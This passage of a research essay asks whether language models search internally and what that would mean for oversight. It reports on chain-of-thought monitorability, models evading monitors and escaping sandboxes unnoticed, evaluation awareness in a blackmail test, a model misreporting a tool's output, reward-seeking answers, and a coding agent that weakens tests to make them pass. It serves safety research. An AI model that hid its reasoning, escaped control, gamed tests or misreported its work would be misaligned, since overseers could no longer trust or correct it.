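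On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, replacing that step with a random alternative produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the middle step worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer did, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8".

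The lens also shows how much of the network's depth a chain of steps takes up. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. With the network's depth scaled to 100 layers, 21 ranked first in the lens's list at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. In patching experiments, the answer depended on these values at the same depths.

A planned rhyme is the evidence most closely related to the dispute about continuations. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". Most of the experiments on open models changed the rhyme sound, which left it unclear whether the model had chosen a word. This swap replaced the word but kept the sound,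 and the model changed the preceding word to fit. This is only one example, and because the researchers made the swap at every token, it doesn't show how early in the line the model depended on "fight". The earliest change they report is one word before the rhyme.

In another experiment, a model had to choose between A and B. The prompt said that it had chosen A before, that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and that it should consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. After a happy outcome, the lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model chose A. After a sad one, it showed words such as "switch", and the model chose B. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" representations reversed the choice in both cases.

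The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the chosen one appeared strongly in the lens. The model may never have compared them, because the rule "happy, so repeat" needs no look-ahead. Or it may have compared them in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance.

Other experiments indicate that models do a good deal of work outside this part. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and was asked to name a famous author in that language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It could also wrap lines at the right width while the lens showed no trace of the line length, though numbers appeared in the lens when the researchers asked for the length. Ordinary writing may therefore depend on computations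 that the lens misses, so failing to find rival continuations with it would be weak evidence that there are none.

### Predicting edits that an agent has yet to make

Coding agents let researchers look for foresight over much longer periods. A coding agent is a language model that works on a program over dozens of steps, reading files, changing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained linear probes on the residual streams of two such models. The probes predicted, with some accuracy, whether the current code would parse, whether it passed its tests and whether an edit had broken something that used to work.

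The probes predicted correctness with an AUC of up to 0.83. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of code chosen at random, a probe with that AUC would score the correct one higher 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other without further training.

Other probes predicted the outcome of edits that the agent hadn't made yet, and did better than chance up to about 25 steps in advance. Silva and colleagues call this distance the agent's "latent programming horizon". Predictions that beat chance can still be far from reliable, and the figure of 0.83 is only for the current code.

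A probe could predict the outcome of an edit 25 steps ahead even if the model hadn't planned that far. If a task is hard, an edit now and an edit much later are both likely to fail, so a probe that detected difficulty would predict both. The agent also writes down its reasoning and sees test results. By step 10, it may already have written down which function it intends to rewrite at step 30, and its activations would reflect that. To show planning inside the model, an experimenter would have to change the predicted outcome in the activations and find that the agent chose a different edit. Even that would not show that the agent had compared its approach with another.

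### Hard answers and fast recognition

The time a person needs for a problem doesn't show how a model solves it. A grandmaster may spend ten minutes comparing lines of play before choosing a move that a chess network finds in one forward pass. A test that measured the network's reasoning in human time would count this as ten minutes, even if the network had only recognised a pattern. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough for a model to decide which of several visible options to take. It could do this by comparing where the options lead, or by having learned which kind of option usually turns out well.

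The octopus problem allows the same two explanations. A model could pair off the tentacles in different ways and count the results, which would at least involve generating alternatives. It could also recognise a standard type of counting problem and multiply 7 by 5 by 3. Both methods give 105, and both could benefit from 300 meaningless numbers before the answer, since the extra positions could hold either pairings or parts of the multiplication.

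## What internal search would change for oversight

An overseer would have seen only Claude Opus 4.5's answer, 105, however the model counted the handcuffed tentacles. Much of what troubles overseers comes from not seeing the reasoning, whether or not the model compares options. For example, a model that recalls that Dallas is in Texas without writing it down has hidden a step of reasoning, but it hasn't ranked or rejected anything. Search would add further problems for oversight, though it might also help in some ways.

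### When hard reasoning need not be written

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another language model. It typically reviews both the actions an AI agent takes and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

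Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal why it is about to do something. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers invest in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

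Chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile because it depends on models having to write out hard reasoning. If a harmful plan needed more dependent steps than fit in one forward pass, the model would have to write some of them down, where a monitor could find them. If the plan does fit in one forward pass, the model may still write it down, but only because of a tendency it learned in training.

Suppose a small firm asks a model to recommend accounting software, and the model's developer owns one of the products. The model could deliberately favour that product without any internal search, because it only has to recall who owns it, which takes a single step. Its written reasoning could discuss prices and features at length without ever mentioning the owner.

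Developers' safety arguments depend on how much a model can do through internal search. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core part of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

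### Monitoring at the end of 2026

GPT-6 Astra's model card reports a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI concludes, largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its chain-of-thought monitors, that models of Astra's class could do so under adversarial conditions. In its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning. So models have become better able to evade monitors, though they seem less inclined to. Inclination is much harder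 to measure than ability, especially in a model that can recognise a test.

AISI's own tests, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises them, include these two comparisons:

| Test | Earlier models | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working | About 6 minutes for a strong competition student | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to leave the weakest simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

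The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% horizon on a broader set of tasks is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier trend implied only about 7 minutes by 2028. Astra also uses recurrent depth, in which a network runs some of its layers more than once, but OpenAI says that most or all of the drop in monitorability has other causes.

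The sandbox test ran the agent in an isolated environment that limited what it could reach, with a monitor that checked only its actions. The 45% figure leaves out the 64% of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so unnoticed exits made up about 16% of all its episodes. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly every exit that needed the most complex actions. The test doesn't show whether the model's written reasoning would have revealed the exits, but it does suggest that overseers can't rely on watching actions alone if that reasoning becomes less informative.

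Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In earlier work, OpenAI found that this control weakened as models reasoned for longer and after further training, and judged that it was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. 凤凰网科技 reports that the recent models AISI tested were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

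In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how the foundations of oversight were likely to weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

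Ordinary progress in language models seems to make their reasoning harder to monitor. In a November study, OpenAI measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Base models that predicted text better also reasoned better without writing, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. The European Union's code of practice requires developers to report on monitorability to its AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

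All these findings would be the same if the models recalled facts, recognised patterns or followed a single chain of steps, so they are not evidence of search.

### Rejected options and the standard that ranks them

If a model searched, it would consider and reject options that don't appear in its text. Suppose a coding agent is given a program that fails a test. Before writing anything, it represents two repairs, one that removes the fault and one that weakens the test so that the fault no longer shows. It then writes the honest repair. The overseer sees good work but can't tell that the agent considered another repair, or why it rejected it. The agent may have ranked that repair lower because it was dishonest or because a reviewer was likely to notice, and these reasons lead to different behaviour when nobody is reviewing.

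If the agent had compared the repairs in its chain of thought, a monitor could have read both, along with the reasons given. Sampling the agent's answer many times might occasionally produce the second repair, but this would only show how likely the agent is to write it.

The reason for a rejection matters because it depends on the standard by which the model ranks its options. Write C for the set of candidates and q for the score that the model gives each of them. A model that searches outputs

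$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y\in C} q(y)$$

Training scores only the output ŷ, so q can differ from what the developers reward as long as both put the same candidate first, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors. In the coding example, with made-up scores out of ten, it could look like this:

| Situation | Repair | Works for the user | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with thorough tests | A | 9 | 9 |
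| Training, with thorough tests | B | 4 | 4 |
| New project, with few tests | C | 9 | 7 |
| New project, with few tests | D | 4 | 8 |

In training, repair A ranks first both by how well it works and by how many tests it passes. On the new project, a model that ranks repairs by how well they work still chooses the good one, C, while a model that ranks them by tests passed chooses D.

A model that had only learned the habit of writing repairs like A might well keep writing them, while one that searched for whatever passes the tests could produce a kind of repair it had never written before. The searching model's past outputs are therefore a poorer guide to what it will do in unfamiliar situations, although habits can also carry over in unexpected ways.

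The number of candidates the model compares also matters. Suppose 1% of the repairs it might generate are bad but get the highest score from a faulty standard. If the model generates candidates independently and picks the one that scores best, it has a 1% chance of choosing a bad repair with one candidate, about 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Searching more widely is therefore more dangerous when the standard is faulty, although it helps when the standard is good. If language models can compare only two or three continuations before producing a token, this particular danger is small.

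### Would search be easier to find than habits?

Search also has an advantage for overseers. If a model holds candidates and scores them, overseers can locate, read and alter specific things in its activations. In the Sokoban network, researchers changed the numbers that represented a wall, and the network planned to push a box through it. An overseer with similar access to a language model could read the candidates it had rejected and alter their scores. If the ranking standard turned out to be simple, knowing it would also help to predict the model's behaviour in untested situations, whereas thousands of separate rules of thumb could not be summarised this way.

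This would probably be hard in practice, even with a model that does search. Researchers at first failed to recognise the search in the Sokoban network, which is tiny compared with a language model.

A model that doesn't search can still be unsafe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. An attribution graph showed that the model had computed its own answer while reading the question, and that it attended more strongly to this answer than to the tool's. Favoring one stored answer over another doesn't require comparing consequences, but the user still received a misleading account of what the tool had done.

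During training, the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The researchers traced this to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with answers left in the original language. A habit learned this way could do serious damage in another setting, and an overseer who looked only for candidates and scores would miss it.

How much a hidden search could achieve also depends on how far ahead it can look. GPT-5.4 managed seven steps on star graphs with examples in the prompt, which is too few for an elaborate scheme. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra is much better at tasks that require serial reasoning, so the limit is probably higher now. An agent could also bias its output without a long plan, by making the same shallow comparison at thousands of tokens and using the same standard to favor one direction slightly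 each time. Comparing many outputs should make this bias detectable, even if no single output looks wrong.

Finding a language model's internal search would not be enough to predict its output. In the "forgotten" puzzles, the chess network Leela found the winning line, but its late layers then overrode it. If a language model worked like this, an overseer might find that the search ranks continuations by a sound standard and still get a harmful output, or might correct a bad standard and see no change in the output.

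### Describing activations in words

To find candidates or a ranking standard with a probe, an overseer has to know beforehand what to look for. A natural language autoencoder, the tool with which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the rabbit couplet, doesn't need a question. As in that experiment, one copy of the model describes an activation vector h, and a second copy rebuilds it from the description z, which is under 500 tokens long. Reinforcement learning improves the first copy and ordinary training the second. Both reduce the same error, where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt vector:

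$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out something important should lead to a bad reconstruction, but the formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled.

The measure of success was the fraction of the variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain, which is 0 if the second copy always outputs the average vector and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. This fraction rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions, which suggests that the descriptions were not a private code between the two copies. The 20 to 40 percent of the variance that remains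 unexplained could include information about a rejected candidate.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The autoencoder's most useful results for oversight concern whether a model suspects it is being tested. One safety test measures whether Opus 4.6 will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair. In one run, the model did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

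To measure this more broadly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model check the descriptions for signs of awareness. They counted a response as aware if at least one description showed such signs. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text.

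Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measured awareness, and steering it away lowered it. On eleven evaluations they also rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. They conclude that the measure can be used to rank evaluations but not to determine how strongly a model suspects anything. On the blackmail test, the autoencoder detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in its own text, apparently because the autoencoder was applied to only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long.

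Anthropic now uses its internal access to models in regular audits. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, it's hard to know how much to trust a good result.

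### How far to trust the descriptions

Autoencoder descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check claims about the text that Opus 4.6 was reading, and claims about the text's general theme were correct more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Training did not reduce the rate of false claims, and the second copy was only a weak check on them.

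These error rates apply only to claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original. A claim that the model is weighing two answers has no original to check it against, so researchers have to test it in other ways.

The choice of layer can also determine what an autoencoder finds. The researchers tested autoencoders on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that graded it. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network mentioned these errors. Descriptions from one trained two thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not the idea behind them. With the earlier layer, AI auditors could sometimes find the root cause without the model's training data, which previous work had relied on.

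### Editing a reward that the model never mentions

One experiment came close to reading and changing a standard that a model uses to choose its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but included a line in its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without this line, but with it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Descriptions of its activations referred to the reward for even numbers, a suspicion that this was a test, and an unresolved choice between odd and even answers.

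The researchers then edited the descriptions at the end of the reward line, changing "reward" to "penalty", and turned the difference into a steering vector. When they added it at that one token, the model gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number. The edit left the words "odd" and "even" unchanged, so the vector can't have worked just by promoting the word for the new answer. It seems to have changed the model's choice by changing how the model represented the reward.

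The researchers found that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle. The result can also be explained without search. The prompt supplied both options, and a model that had learned to give whichever answer earns a reward would respond to the edit the same way without working out what follows from either answer. A test for search would also need to change the value of the odd numbers, but this edit changed the value of the even ones, which the model was already choosing.
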